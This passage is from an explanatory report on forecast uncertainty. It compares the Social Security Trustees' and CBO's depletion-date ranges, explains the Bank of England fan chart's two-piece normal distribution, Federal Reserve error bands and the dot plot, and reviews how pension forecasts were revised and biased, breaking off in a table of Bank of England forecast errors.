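The size of the simulated shocks comes from past data, so the choice of years matters. The fertility record includes the baby boom, when the rate peaked at 3.68 children per woman in 1957, and partly for this reason the 2023 version gave a range of 0.83 to 3.15 for 2097. Between 1990 and 2007 fertility stayed between 1.97 and 2.12, and a modeller who fitted the equation to those years alone would almost certainly have produced a far narrower range. The actuaries also left out 1997 when they fitted the equations for recovery from disability, because a change in the law had more than doubled the rate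 for men that year. This is defensible for a projection of current law, but it excludes a kind of shock that does happen.

The model also has few links between inputs. Bye and colleagues note that fertility has fallen significantly since the start of the Great Recession, yet the model's fertility equation depends only on past fertility, so a simulated recession never lowers births. Stronger links could widen the range considerably. If all the groups of inputs hurt the programme at the same time, the standard deviation of the shortfall would approach 2.98 points, the sum of the groups' separate standard deviations and about double the model's 1.51. Some links would narrow the range, such as one between higher wages and longer lives.

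Other inputs, including the share of people who work and the rates of retirement, marriage and divorce, get no random shocks of their own. The hardest omission to fix is a lasting shift unlike any in the data, and this is the main reason the Trustees warn that the true range may be wider. Randomly shifting the normal level in each run helps, but the size of that shift also comes from historical data.

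### The Congressional Budget Office's ranges

CBO, which analyses the budget for Congress, simulated the same programme before the Trustees did, in *Uncertainty in Social Security's Long-Term Finances* (2001). CBO's method is similar. It estimates a probability distribution for each input, generally from past values, then repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates the programme's finances.

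The Congressional Research Service's *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security* compared the two models' results when the Trustees' high-cost depletion date was 2028. The Trustees' model gave an 80 percent chance of depletion between 2030 and 2040, and CBO's gave an 80 percent chance of depletion between 2028 and 2037. The ranges are nearly the same width, but CBO's starts two years earlier and ends three years earlier. The similar widths are weak evidence that either range is right, because both teams estimated variability from the same period of American history.

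CBO's more recent projections give a single year for depletion. CBO (2022) projected that the combined funds would run out in 2033 and described its projections as subject to considerable uncertainty. *Social Security's Finances* (Dahl 2026), Senate testimony by CBO's chief of long-term analysis, also gives 2033. Neither document gives a range to compare with the Trustees' 80 percent range, which has narrowed to 2033–2037 as depletion has come closer.

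CBO and the Social Security Trustees have differed mainly in their central projections. In 2016, CBO expected the combined funds to run out in 2029, five years before the Trustees' date, according to *CBO Releases Additional Details on Social Security Projections*, a post by the budget watchdog CRFB. That gap is about half the width of either 80 percent range in the Congressional Research Service's comparison, so switching from one agency's model to the other's could move the date as far as a fairly bad outcome within one model.

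Much of the disagreement between CBO and the Trustees comes from assumptions that past data cannot settle. People pay Social Security tax only on earnings up to a yearly limit, so the taxable share of all earnings falls when high earners' pay grows fastest. The Concord Coalition's *CBO's Latest Social Security Projections Differ from Trustees* explains that CBO expected this share to keep falling until the mid-2050s, while the Trustees held it constant. The agencies also differed over the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits, part of which goes to the programme. CBO assumed that tax brackets would rise with prices, as current law says, while the Trustees assumed that they would rise with wages after ten years, which brings in less revenue.

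The Trustees' simulation captures little of this disagreement because the taxable share of earnings is not among its 55 random inputs. All 5,000 runs essentially use the Trustees' own assumption. In the Trustees' separate sensitivity tests, changing the taxable share by one percentage point changes the 75-year shortfall by about 0.13 percent of payroll. Making the taxable share a random input would widen the simulated range somewhat, but someone would still have to decide where to centre that input.

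The agencies' depletion dates are now only one fiscal year apart. Dahl's is fiscal year 2033, which ends in September, and the Trustees' is the third quarter of 2034. Because the reserves are so close to running out, differences in assumptions have little time to affect these dates, but they have much more time to affect a 75-year projection. CBO's 2022 estimate of the long-run shortfall was 4.9 percent of payroll, while the Trustees' 2023 report estimated 3.61 percent. The gap of 1.3 points is nearly as large as the standard deviation of 1.51 that the Trustees' model produced from all its random inputs together.

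## How is a central bank fan chart made?

The Bank of England built its fan chart largely from the judgement of the people who set policy, whereas the Social Security Trustees' percentile bands come from a model. The Bank published its first fan chart, showing inflation over the next two years, in February 1996 and added one for economic growth in November 1997. Britton and colleagues, who worked on the Bank's forecasts, described the method in 1998.

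Readers had mistaken the edges of the older chart's shaded area for upper and lower bounds, and the Bank saw other problems with the chart. The line through the middle looked precise, so people gave small movements in it too much weight. The shaded area extended equally far above and below the line, even when the forecasters thought a miss in one direction was much more likely. People at the Bank spent at least as much time discussing how the central projection might be wrong as adjusting it, but the chart showed none of that discussion. The Bank hoped a fan chart would draw public debate towards the risks and make clear that it did not claim to know the exact inflation rate two years ahead.

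### Choosing the centre, the width and the skew

For each date, the forecasters choose a centre, a width and a skew, which is how far the distribution leans to one side. Since 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee has made these choices, with advice from the Bank's staff.

The centre of the fan chart is the mode, the most likely path for inflation. To get it, the committee agrees on the most likely assumptions about the economy, and the staff run them through an economic model.

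The staff based the initial width of the distribution on the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years. The committee then decided whether the next two years looked more or less uncertain than that, and the staff widened or narrowed the distribution to match. Britton and colleagues warned that forecasters are always tempted to think the present is unusually uncertain.

The skew took the most work. In 1997 several building societies (mortgage lenders owned by their customers) became banks, and their customers received windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of this money in the first year, but thought they were much more likely to spend more than it assumed than less. To quantify this kind of risk, the staff reran the model with the alternative assumption and multiplied the effect on inflation by a probability that the committee chose. Suppose heavy spending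 would add 1 percentage point to inflation and the committee gave it a 30 percent probability, while more expensive imports would add half a point and had a 20 percent probability. The skew would be 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4 points. The Bank treated this total as the gap between the mean and the mode, because a probability-weighted average of the alternatives is an estimate of the mean.

The committee met three times over the month or so before publication. If the finished chart did not fit the committee's overall view, the staff revised the assumptions or the probabilities. An outsider could not have reproduced the result, but the Bank recorded each decision behind the chart, and Britton and colleagues expected to use that record later to find out which judgements had been wrong.

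### The two-piece normal distribution

A normal distribution is symmetric, so it cannot show a skew. The Bank instead used a two-piece normal, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at the mode. If *m* is the mode, *s*₁ the spread below it and *s*₂ the spread above it, the height of the curve at an inflation rate *x* is:

- *C* × exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2*s*₁²) when *x* is below the mode
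- *C* × exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / 2*s*₂²) when *x* is above the mode

The constant *C* is 0.8 / (*s*₁ + *s*₂), which makes the total probability equal 1. (The 0.8 here and below is √(2/π), or 0.798.) The two halves have the same height where they meet, so the probability in each is proportional to its spread. Three results follow:

- The chance of an outcome below the mode is *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂).
- The mean is *m* + 0.8 × (*s*₂ − *s*₁).
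- The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is *s*₁ × *s*₂ + 0.36 × (*s*₂ − *s*₁)².

If a forecast has a mode of 2.0 percent, *s*₁ = 1.0 and *s*₂ = 1.5, the chance that inflation falls below 2.0 percent is 1.0 / 2.5, or 40 percent. The mean is 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4 percent. The median is about 2.3 percent, because another 10 percent of the probability lies between the mode and that point, which brings the total below it to 50 percent.

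The Bank worked in the other direction, from the committee's choices to the two spreads. Suppose the committee wants a mode of 2.0, a skew of 0.4 and a variance of 1.59. The skew requires *s*₂ − *s*₁ to be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The variance then requires *s*₁ × *s*₂ to be 1.59 − 0.09, or 1.5, and the only positive spreads that satisfy both conditions are 1.0 and 1.5. Britton and colleagues write the curve with one spread, σ, and a skewness parameter, γ, which is negative when the risks are on the upside. In this example γ is about −0.38.

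### What a reader of the central line misses

The next table compares this forecast with a symmetric one that has the same mode.

| | *s*₁ = 1.0, *s*₂ = 1.0 | *s*₁ = 1.0, *s*₂ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Chance of inflation below 1 percent | 16% | 13% |
| Chance of inflation above 3 percent | 16% | 30% |

The central line is the same in both cases, with inflation exactly on the Bank's 2 percent target. But the chance of inflation above 3 percent, which would require the governor to write an open letter of explanation to the finance minister, is almost twice as high in the skewed case.

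The error also builds up over time. If every year's forecast had this skew and the forecasts were right on average, inflation would average 2.4 percent while the central line stayed at 2.0. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to the mode because the Bank's goal concerned average inflation over a number of years. The mode is the best single figure only for someone who regards every miss as equally bad, whatever its size, and few people who rely on inflation forecasts do.

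The Bank drew the bands in a way that made the mode more prominent. The staff started at the mode and moved outwards on both sides, keeping the two edges at equal heights on the curve, until the band between them held 10 percent of the probability. They coloured this band the darkest red, then added lighter pairs of bands, each pair holding another 10 percent, until the fan covered 90 percent. They left the last 10 percent as white space. In the example, the darkest band runs from 1.9 to 2.2 and the whole fan from 0.4 to 4.5. The median and the mean are outside the darkest band.

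Wallis proposed bands with equal probability above and below them, like the Trustees' percentile bands. The whole fan would barely change, running from 0.5 to 4.6, but the darkest band would run from 2.2 to 2.5 and no longer contain the mode. Two correct charts of the same distribution can therefore give quite different impressions of where inflation is heading.

The gap between the mode and the mean can be large. According to Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, the Bank's November 2022 inflation forecast had a mode, or most likely rate, of 0.84 percent and a mean of 1.34 percent. Deputy Governor Ramsden called the skew "historically large" and linked it to the risk that domestically generated inflation would persist. The mode was 1.2 points below the target and the mean was 0.7 points below, so a reader who saw only the mode would have had a stronger reason to expect interest rates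 to fall.

Even full fan charts don't show which inflation and growth outcomes go together, because each variable has its own chart. A rise in oil prices tends to raise inflation and reduce growth, while a surge in demand raises both. The early fans also assumed constant interest rates, so they left out uncertainty about the Bank's own decisions.

### Past errors, simulations and judgement

The Bank based the fan's starting width on past forecast errors and adjusted it by judgement. A forecaster can also use past errors alone or take the width from a statistical model.

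The US Federal Reserve bases its fan charts on past forecast errors. Its committee members and regional bank presidents each submit projections four times a year, and the staff draw a fan around the median. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July explains that the width comes from the errors of various private and government forecasters between 2006 and 2025. For each horizon, the staff square the errors, average them and take the square root. They add this root mean squared error to the median and subtract it from the median to get a band, which should have about a 70 percent chance of containing the outcome if the future is about as uncertain as the past 20 years and the risks are balanced.

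Different formulas can turn the same errors into bands of different widths. If errors follow a normal distribution with a root mean squared error of 1 point, the Federal Reserve's method gives a band of plus or minus 1 point. The Bank's chart before 1996 used the average absolute error, which would give a band of plus or minus 0.8 points that contains the outcome about 58 percent of the time. A 90 percent fan would need plus or minus 1.6 points. Readers who compare bands from different publishers therefore need to compare the stated probabilities too.

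*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method as a rough guide to future errors. Its main advantage is that the band is clearly linked to forecasters' past performance, though a few unusual years can shape the band. For consumer price inflation, the Federal Reserve's July figures are plus or minus 1.0 percentage points for 2026, 1.6 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2028, so the fan narrows slightly in its final year. Inflation is unlikely to be easier to forecast for 2028 than for 2027, so the narrowing is probably an accident of a short record.

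Bands based only on past errors also cannot respond to current conditions. The Federal Reserve therefore asks each participant whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to that of the past 20 years, and whether the risks lean one way. It prints the answers as bar charts below the fan and leaves the fan symmetric. The Bank's method in the 1990s instead combined past errors and judgement in a single fan. The Federal Reserve's approach makes it easier to check which information comes from past errors and which from judgement, but readers who look only at the fan will miss the judgements.

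A model can adjust a fan chart's width and skew to current data. *Unknown measures* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes an "Inflation-at-Risk" model that estimates the risks around inflation from economic conditions. In this model, higher inflation expectations are particularly important for the risk of high inflation, and growing slack in the economy for the risk of low inflation. The model can show the risk of an extreme outcome rising before inflation changes direction. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods like this have clearer foundations than the Bank's fan charts, which mixed past errors with judgement, but accepts that such estimates are only as good as past data.

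Model-based bands can be too narrow or too wide. The Trustees warn that theirs may be too narrow, but Britton and colleagues reported that economic forecasters had been more accurate than the statistical uncertainty of their models implied. This is plausible, since forecasters can correct for events they know about, such as a tax change or a strike, that a model run mechanically would miss.

Judgement is the only source that can take account of something with no precedent, such as the 1997 windfalls, but it is also the hardest to check. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, which also used the two-piece normal for its inflation fans, tried to make judgement more systematic. *Fan Charts as Useful 'Maps' for an Inflation-Targeting Central Bank* (Virmani, 2004) showed how the Riksbank's method can add subjective views to a model's forecast in a consistent way. A forecaster with no record of past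 errors has to rely on judgement or on a model, which will itself contain a good deal of judgement.

### The Federal Reserve's dot plot

The dot plot, the Federal Reserve's best-known chart of the future, shows how much policymakers disagree, not how uncertain the forecast is. The Fed has published it four times a year since 2012. For the end of each of the next few years, it has one dot per policymaker, marking the interest rate that the policymaker thinks would be appropriate if the economy develops as he or she expects. If all the policymakers agreed, the dots for each date would form a single row, but the future interest rate would still be uncertain.

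The table shows how much the two differ in the June 2026 projections for 2027. The last column adds and subtracts the average past error.

| Projection for 2027, in percent | Median | Lowest to highest submission | 70 percent band from past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.3 | 1.9–2.9 | 0.5–4.1 |
| Unemployment | 4.3 | 4.0–4.6 | 2.9–5.7 |
| Inflation | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 | 0.7–3.9 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 3.6 | 2.9–4.4 | 1.8–5.4 |

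The ranges in the third column cover all 18 submissions, yet the 70 percent bands are about two to five times as wide. The Federal Reserve points out this difference in a box on forecast uncertainty near the end of the report. Anyone who took the range of submissions as a range of likely outcomes would be far too confident. The same mistake is possible with any survey of experts, because experts who share data and models can agree closely and all be wrong.

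The Federal Reserve says its interest-rate band is "not strictly consistent" with the dots, because the dots describe appropriate policy and are not forecasts of the most likely outcome.

The median dot can also mislead. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reported that in June nine of the 18 policymakers who submitted dots expected to raise rates by the end of 2026, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. With an even number of dots, the median is the average of the middle two, here no change and a quarter-point rise. No policymaker chose the published median of 3.8 percent (3.75 before rounding). The dots are also anonymous, so readers cannot link a policymaker's view of interest rates to their inflation forecast.

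There were 18 dots instead of 19 because Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's new chair, declined to submit one. Warsh has long argued that this kind of guidance ties policymakers to a path even when the data change, and in June he set up a review of the Federal Reserve's communications, including the dot plot. He said he would not be surprised to see a new framework by the end of the year. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026) noted that the most important changes would probably need his colleagues' approval. Mervyn King is among the leaders of Warsh's five reviews, according to ABC News' *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026). King was the Bank of England's chief economist when it introduced the fan chart.

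The format had not changed by November 2026. The June charts follow the same design as those in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), and the Federal Reserve (2026) published another set of projections in September. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks that Warsh is probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it is worth. But frequent misses are a better reason to make the error bands as prominent as the dots than to stop publishing forecasts, since readers who no longer see the forecasts will still have to guess.

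### The Riksbank's interest-rate path

In 2007 the Riksbank began publishing a forecast of its own interest rate in a form closer to a fan chart. The forecast showed one path, which a majority of the bank's board had agreed on, with 50, 75 and 90 percent probability bands around it. The bank based the width of the bands on how far interest rates in financial markets had differed from the rate it later set.

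A central bank is uncertain about its own future decisions because they depend on an economy it cannot predict. A rate path with bands shows households and investors the rate the bank expects and roughly how far the actual rate might move from it. The dot plot shows neither, but it does show disagreement among policymakers that a single agreed path hides. The Riksbank's inflation forecast also assumes the interest rates the bank expects to set, which removes an inconsistency in the early British fans, so readers do not have to work out what inflation would be if the bank did nothing.

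## How have published pension dates been revised?

In 1997 the Social Security Trustees expected the combined reserves to run out in 2029. In 2003 they expected 2042, and in every report since 2012 they have given 2033, 2034 or 2035. The Trustees publish a date each year and explain what changed, so readers can trace the revisions and the reasons for them.

### The dates since 1983

The table shows the Trustees' best estimates in selected reports, with the 75-year shortfall as a percentage of taxable payroll. The last column compares each date with the current one.

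| Report | 75-year shortfall | Combined reserves run out | Compared with 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | None (surplus of 0.02) | Not within 75 years | |
| 1985 | 0.41 | 2049 | 15 years later |
| 1990 | 0.91 | 2043 | 9 years later |
| 1993 | 1.46 | 2036 | 2 years later |
| 1994 | 2.13 | 2029 | 5 years earlier |
| 1997 | 2.23 | 2029 | 5 years earlier |
| 2000 | 1.89 | 2037 | 3 years later |
| 2003 | 1.92 | 2042 | 8 years later |
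| 2008 | 1.70 | 2041 | 7 years later |
| 2010 | 1.92 | 2037 | 3 years later |
| 2012 | 2.67 | 2033 | 1 year earlier |
| 2019 | 2.78 | 2035 | 1 year later |
| 2023 | 3.61 | 2034 | Same |
| 2026 | 4.42 | 2034 | Same |

The Trustees changed how they calculate the shortfall in 1988 and again in 1991, so the earliest figures are not strictly comparable with the rest.

The Social Security Trustees list no depletion date for the 1983 report, because they projected that the reserves would last throughout its 75-year period, which ended in 2057. Many accounts nevertheless give 2063 as the date. According to the Congressional Research Service, the report also had a figure for the reserves in 2060, so 2063 probably comes from someone extending the projected decline a few more years, which is a plausible reading of the projection.

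The reserves have not run out yet, so the last column compares old forecasts with a new forecast. But many of the old dates fall outside the Trustees' current 95 percent range. If Congress does not change the law, the reports of the mid-1990s were probably too pessimistic and those from 2002 to 2008 too optimistic.

The simulated ranges that the Trustees have published since 2003 should be easier to judge than single dates. The 95 percent range was 2031 to 2040 in the 2023 report and 2032 to 2039 in the 2025 and 2026 reports. All three ranges include 2034, but that is weak evidence that they are sound, because the Trustees centred them all close to that year.

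The 2003 report is a harder test, because its best estimate of the depletion date was 2042, eight years later than today's estimate of 2034. In 2023 the range began three years before a best estimate that was 11 years away, and in 2026 it began two years before one that was eight years away. Both gaps were about a quarter of the time left until depletion. If the same proportion held in 2003, when depletion was 39 years away, the range would have begun around 2032 and included 2034. But the method the actuaries used before 2021 gave a range for the 75-year shortfall about a fifth narrower than the current method does. If the range for the date was narrower by a similar amount, it would have begun around 2034. This rough arithmetic puts today's date near the early edge of the simulation's range in 2003.

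Small changes in the date can also give a false impression of a trend. Between 2021 and 2025 the date alternated between 2034 and 2035. The Social Security Administration's *Combined Funds Move Back a Year to 2034* (2023) gave a date "one year earlier than projected last year". The agency's 2025 release, published by Foster Folly News as *Social Security Board of Trustees Releases Annual Report on Financial Status* (2025), used the same words. Someone who saw only those two releases would think depletion had come two years closer, although the 2025 date was the same as the one the Congressional Research Service had reported for 2021.

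### Most of the growth in the shortfall was predictable

Each report covers the next 75 years, so every year the Trustees drop one year and add a new one at the end. The 1983 projection balanced because surpluses in the first half of the period slightly outweighed deficits in the second. Each year added was therefore another year of deficit.

In a 1983 article, *Actuarial Status of the … Trust Funds*, the programme's chief actuary, Harry Ballantyne, put the cost in 2057 at 15.42 percent of payroll and income at about 13.2 percent. Adding one year with that 2.2-point gap to a 75-year average raises the shortfall by 2.2 / 75, or about 0.03 points. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) also attributes 0.03 points of the 1984 increase to the moving window. The projected annual gap in 2100 is 6.6 points, and the moving window now adds about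 0.07 points a year to the shortfall.

Chu and Burkhalter, who work for the Social Security Administration, sort every change since 1983 into six causes. The table shows their totals beside those the Congressional Research Service reproduced from the 2023 edition. Positive numbers mean a larger shortfall. The last column adds up the yearly changes since 1983, ignoring their signs, so increases and decreases do not cancel.

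| Cause | Net change, 1983–2023 | Net change, 1983–2026 | Sum of yearly changes, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the 75-year window | 2.32 | 2.51 | 2.5 |
| Economic data and assumptions | 1.07 | 0.90 | 3.4 |
| Demographic data and assumptions | −0.11 | 0.51 | 3.1 |
| Disability data and assumptions | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Legislation and regulation | −0.06 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Methods and programme data | −0.05 | −0.05 | 3.9 |
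| **Total** | 3.62 | 4.44 | 15.5 |

The moving window accounts for 64 percent of the increase to 2023 and 56 percent of the increase to 2026. This effect was predictable from the 1983 report, and Ballantyne warned at the time that the balance was "a moving average that is recomputed each year". The Concord Coalition argues in *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* that anyone who understood the measure could have foreseen the fund's "roller coaster" path. But Koitz (1997), in *Social Security Financing Reform*, a history of the 1983 law for Congress, found that the committees concentrated on the 75-year average and that few members understood that a period of deficits would follow the surpluses.

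The economic share of the total fell from 30 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2026, partly because the Trustees became more optimistic about wages. Population changes had slightly reduced the shortfall by 2023, but by 2026 they had increased it by half a point. A breakdown by cause therefore describes past revisions but is a poor guide to the cause of the next one.

Net totals also understate the effect of some causes. Changes in methods and programme data have almost cancelled out since 1983, but they moved the shortfall by about 0.3 points in each of the 1985, 1994, 2008, 2013 and 2021 reports, raising it in some and lowering it in others. In 1985 most of the change came from a correction to how the actuaries estimated the ages of immigrants. Many of these revisions reflected changes to the model, though readers tend to treat a revision as new information about the world.

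Koitz points out that Congress also left no margin for bad news in 1983, because it used best estimates for the long run. Many members would have seen more pessimistic assumptions as exaggerating the problem. Even with an unbiased forecast and no moving window, a plan that only just balances on the best estimate has roughly an even chance of falling short.

### Why the date and the shortfall move separately

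The Trustees reported the same 75-year shortfall, 1.92 percent of payroll, in 2003, 2005 and 2010, but the projected depletion dates were 2042, 2041 and 2037. The shortfall averages income and cost over 75 years, while the date depends only on the reserves and on income and cost before they run out. A recession cuts payroll taxes immediately, so it can bring the date forward sharply. In the 2009 report, which reflected the start of the Great Recession, the date moved from 2041 to 2037.

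Good years have the opposite effect. The 2003 report put the date 13 years later than the 1997 report had, although the shortfall had fallen only from 2.23 to 1.92 percent. The economy had done better than the Trustees expected, and extra income in the early years goes into the reserves and earns interest. That can pay for many more years of benefits but does little to reduce the deficits projected for the middle of the century.

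The shortfall rose by 0.60 points in 2026, the largest increase since 1994, but the date stayed at 2034. Chu and Burkhalter attribute 0.44 points to population data and assumptions, mainly the lower fertility rate. New laws added 0.16, mostly because the 2025 tax act reduces the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits. Moving the window added 0.07 and changes in methods added 0.05, while economic and disability changes subtracted 0.12.

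The 2025 tax act and lower immigration reduce income before 2034, unlike lower fertility, but other changes offset them. The Trustees now expect average real earnings to grow 0.28 percentage points a year faster until 2035 than they did in the previous report. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reserves also fell by $160 billion in 2025, $21 billion less than the Trustees had projected.

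The change in the shortfall mattered a good deal for legislators. If Congress used an immediate payroll tax increase to keep the programme solvent for 75 years, the increase would have to be 3.65 percentage points according to the 2025 report and 4.25 points according to the 2026 report.

Reserves can also stay close to their projected path while the long-range forecast gets much worse. Koitz found that reserves reached $331 billion at the end of 1992, $86 billion more than the actuaries had projected in 1983, because the economy grew faster than expected. At the end of 1996 they were $567 billion, against a projected $589 billion, but the Trustees had by then moved their depletion date to 2029. Much of that change came in the 1994 report, which moved the date seven years earlier because the Trustees had changed their assumptions about real wages and disability, as well as the sample of earnings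 records they used to project benefits.

The Center for Retirement Research's *Why Social Security Faces a Financial Reckoning Just a Few Years From Now* (2026) attributes the gap between the depletion date projected in 1983 and today's projected date to smaller early surpluses and larger later deficits than anticipated. Koitz's figures suggest this is wrong for the first decade, when reserves grew faster than projected.

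### How large the errors were

The Congressional Research Service compared the Trustees' best estimates since 1983 with outcomes up to 2022. The trust fund ratio in the table is the reserves as a percentage of one year's cost.

| Years ahead | Average error in the cost rate | Average error in the trust fund ratio | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 40 |
| 5 | 6.4% | 13.5% | 36 |
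| 10 | 7.2% | 22.4% | 31 for cost, 19 for the fund |
| 15 | 4.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| 20 | 8.0% | 40.2% | 9 |

These are percentages of the projected values. If the Trustees projected a cost rate of 13 percent for 15 years later, the actual rate was typically about 0.6 percentage points higher or lower. If they projected reserves of 250 percent of a year's cost, the actual figure was typically about 100 percentage points higher or lower. The cost rate's smaller error at 15 years than at ten is almost certainly an accident of the sample, because the 14 forecasts overlap heavily and so contain far fewer than 14 independent tests.

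The trust fund ratio is much harder to forecast than the cost rate because it measures a stock, an amount built up over time, rather than a flow, which starts afresh each year. If the programme costs 5 percent more than projected in one year, the reserves end that year lower by 5 percent of a year's cost. They stay lower even if the next year's forecast is perfect, and they lose the interest on the missing money.

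In the Congressional Research Service's figures, the average cost errors for projections one to 15 years ahead add up to about 90 percent of a year's cost. The reserves would be off by that much if every error ran in the same direction, but by only about 24 percent if the errors were independent from year to year. The trust fund ratio was actually off by an average of 106 percentage points after 15 years. Errors in income and interest also contributed, but a miss of that size suggests that when the Trustees were wrong about costs, they tended to stay wrong in the same direction for years.

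This problem also affects the depletion date. With the reserves falling by about 18 points a year, an error of 106 points would move the date by almost six years. The date has changed less since 2012 because errors have less time to accumulate before depletion, and the Congressional Research Service expects the date to become more accurate as it approaches. The 75-year shortfall is not tied to an approaching date, and it grew by two-thirds between the 2012 and 2026 reports.

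The 1983 scenarios show the same contrast between costs and reserves. Ballantyne published four sets of assumptions, from optimistic to pessimistic. Interpolating between his figures for 2020 and 2030 gives a cost rate for 2026 of about 10.6 percent on the optimistic set, 13.0 and 13.9 percent on the two intermediate sets, and 17.7 percent on the pessimistic one. The actual rate is about 15.4 percent, well within the range he published 43 years ago. But Ballantyne also judged the programme financially sound for 75 years on all but the pessimistic assumptions, and its reserves are now expected to run out in 2034.

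### Were the errors one-sided?

Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared forecasts in the Trustees Reports with outcomes, up to ten years ahead for the finances. They were checking for bias, a tendency to miss in one direction, which averages that ignore sign, like those of the Congressional Research Service, cannot show. In reports before about 2000, some forecasts were too high and others too low. In later reports, nearly all the errors made the programme look healthier than it turned out to be. Costs were higher than forecast and reserves were lower.

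Their most striking result is that only one of 29 ranges between the low-cost and high-cost assumptions contained the actual male life expectancy at 65 in 2010. The 2005 report, looking just five years ahead, forecast 16.6 years, and the outcome was 17.9. They estimate that this error alone meant about 151,000 more men drawing benefits than expected. Ballantyne's 1983 article projected that men would not reach 17.9 years until 2060, 50 years later than they did.

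All 29 ranges forecast the same number, so the one-in-29 figure reflects one large miss repeated over many reports, not 29 independent failures. The scenarios also carry no probability, so nobody can say how many of the ranges should have contained the outcome. But a 28-year run of underestimates is hard to excuse, particularly as the error was still large when the target year was close. Kashin and colleagues think the underestimates arose partly because the actuaries' method involved more than a hundred separate judgements about death rates, the Social Security Administration resisted its outside advisers' recommendations to assume faster gains, and death rates began falling faster around 2000.

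The Great Recession could account for some of the errors, since death rates usually fall a little when unemployment rises. Based on earlier studies, the rise in unemployment would have cut death rates by about 2.3 percent. But the forecasting errors were equivalent to 5.2 percent for men and 7.6 percent for women, and the underestimates began years before the recession.

The evidence of bias in the financial forecasts is weaker. Most of the reports from 2000 to 2008 included forecasts for 2009 to 2012, so one recession, which few people foresaw, produced many of the misses. Kashin and colleagues note that errors in total cost were already large before the recession, but they were much larger during it. The reports of the mid-1990s probably projected depletion too early, while those of the 1980s projected it too late, so the lack of bias before 2000 may partly reflect opposite errors cancelling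 out.

The record since 2010 supports them on fertility more than on mortality. In the *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025), the Trustees say that higher-than-expected death rates improved the outlook in both 2018 and 2019. If the actuaries had responded to the earlier misses by assuming much faster gains in life expectancy, they might well have overshot. Fertility errors have continued in the same direction. Kashin and colleagues found that the 2010 report overestimated that year's fertility by 0.15 children per woman, or about 315,000 births. The Trustees lowered their long-run fertility assumption in 2020, 2024 and 2026, and in 2025 they pushed back the date at which fertility reaches it by ten years.

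Later studies found smaller differences between the Trustees and other forecasters. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 comparison of three-year and five-year projections between 2011 and 2021 by Mark Warshawsky of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He concluded that neither the Trustees nor CBO was "clearly superior". CBO also checked its own projections of Social Security spending and found that they were too high more often than too low, mainly because it misjudged the yearly increases that keep benefits in line with prices. These studies suggest that the Trustees' short-range forecasts were about as good as CBO's, the main alternative. They are much less informative about 20-year forecasts, and they do not test whether the published ranges were wide enough.

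The chief actuary's office estimates how proposed laws would affect the programme's finances. In 42 percent of these assessments since 2000, the estimated effect was smaller than the average forecasting error, and Kashin and colleagues argue that debates over such proposals may therefore not rest on good information. This goes too far for many proposals, because an error in the baseline affects the forecasts both with and without the new law, so it largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Raising the payroll tax by one percentage point brings in about 1 percent of payroll whether the programme's cost turns out to be 15 percent or 16. Their argument is stronger for proposals whose effects depend on the uncertain inputs. For example, the savings from changing the retirement age depend on how long people live.

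### The Trustees' yearly account

In every report since 1983, the Trustees have divided the change in the 75-year shortfall among the causes that Chu and Burkhalter tabulate, and explained the main ones in prose. Readers can therefore distinguish an increase that was bound to happen from one caused by a new law, a change of method or a forecast error. This much detail, which few forecasters publish about their own revisions, also discourages the Trustees from changing an assumption quietly.

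The account explains changes in the shortfall but not in the depletion date, which is the figure most people see. It also compares each forecast with the previous one, so a mistake the actuaries repeat every year may never appear as a revision. The underestimates of male life expectancy lasted for decades despite these yearly explanations. Kashin and colleagues recommended that every report compare all earlier forecasts with what happened and describe what the actuaries learned, as CBO and the Census Bureau already did for their own forecasts.

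The moving window, the largest single cause, has also become less visible in the reports. In the 2025 report, the Trustees attributed the entire net change in the 2013 report to the window. In the 2026 report, they describe that change without mentioning the window, and a general statement covering every year says that the window worsens the balance "by a small amount for each successive report". That is accurate for any one year, but together those small amounts make up more than half of the increase since 1983.

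## How well did central bank bands hold, and why did the Bank of England drop its fan chart?

The Bank of England forecasts only about three years ahead, so its record builds up much faster than the pension actuaries'. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) covers forecasts made between 2015 and 2025. It evaluates only the central projections, so it does not show how often inflation landed inside the fan charts' bands, but the sizes of the errors give a rough idea.

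### Errors before and after the pandemic

The table shows the errors in the Bank's inflation forecasts, in percentage points. The typical error is the root mean squared error, the same measure the Federal Reserve uses to draw its fan. The average miss keeps the signs of the errors, so a positive figure means inflation was higher than forecast on average.

| Years ahead | Typical error, 2015–19 | Typical error, 2022–25 | Average miss, 2015–19 | Average miss, 2022–25 |
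|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
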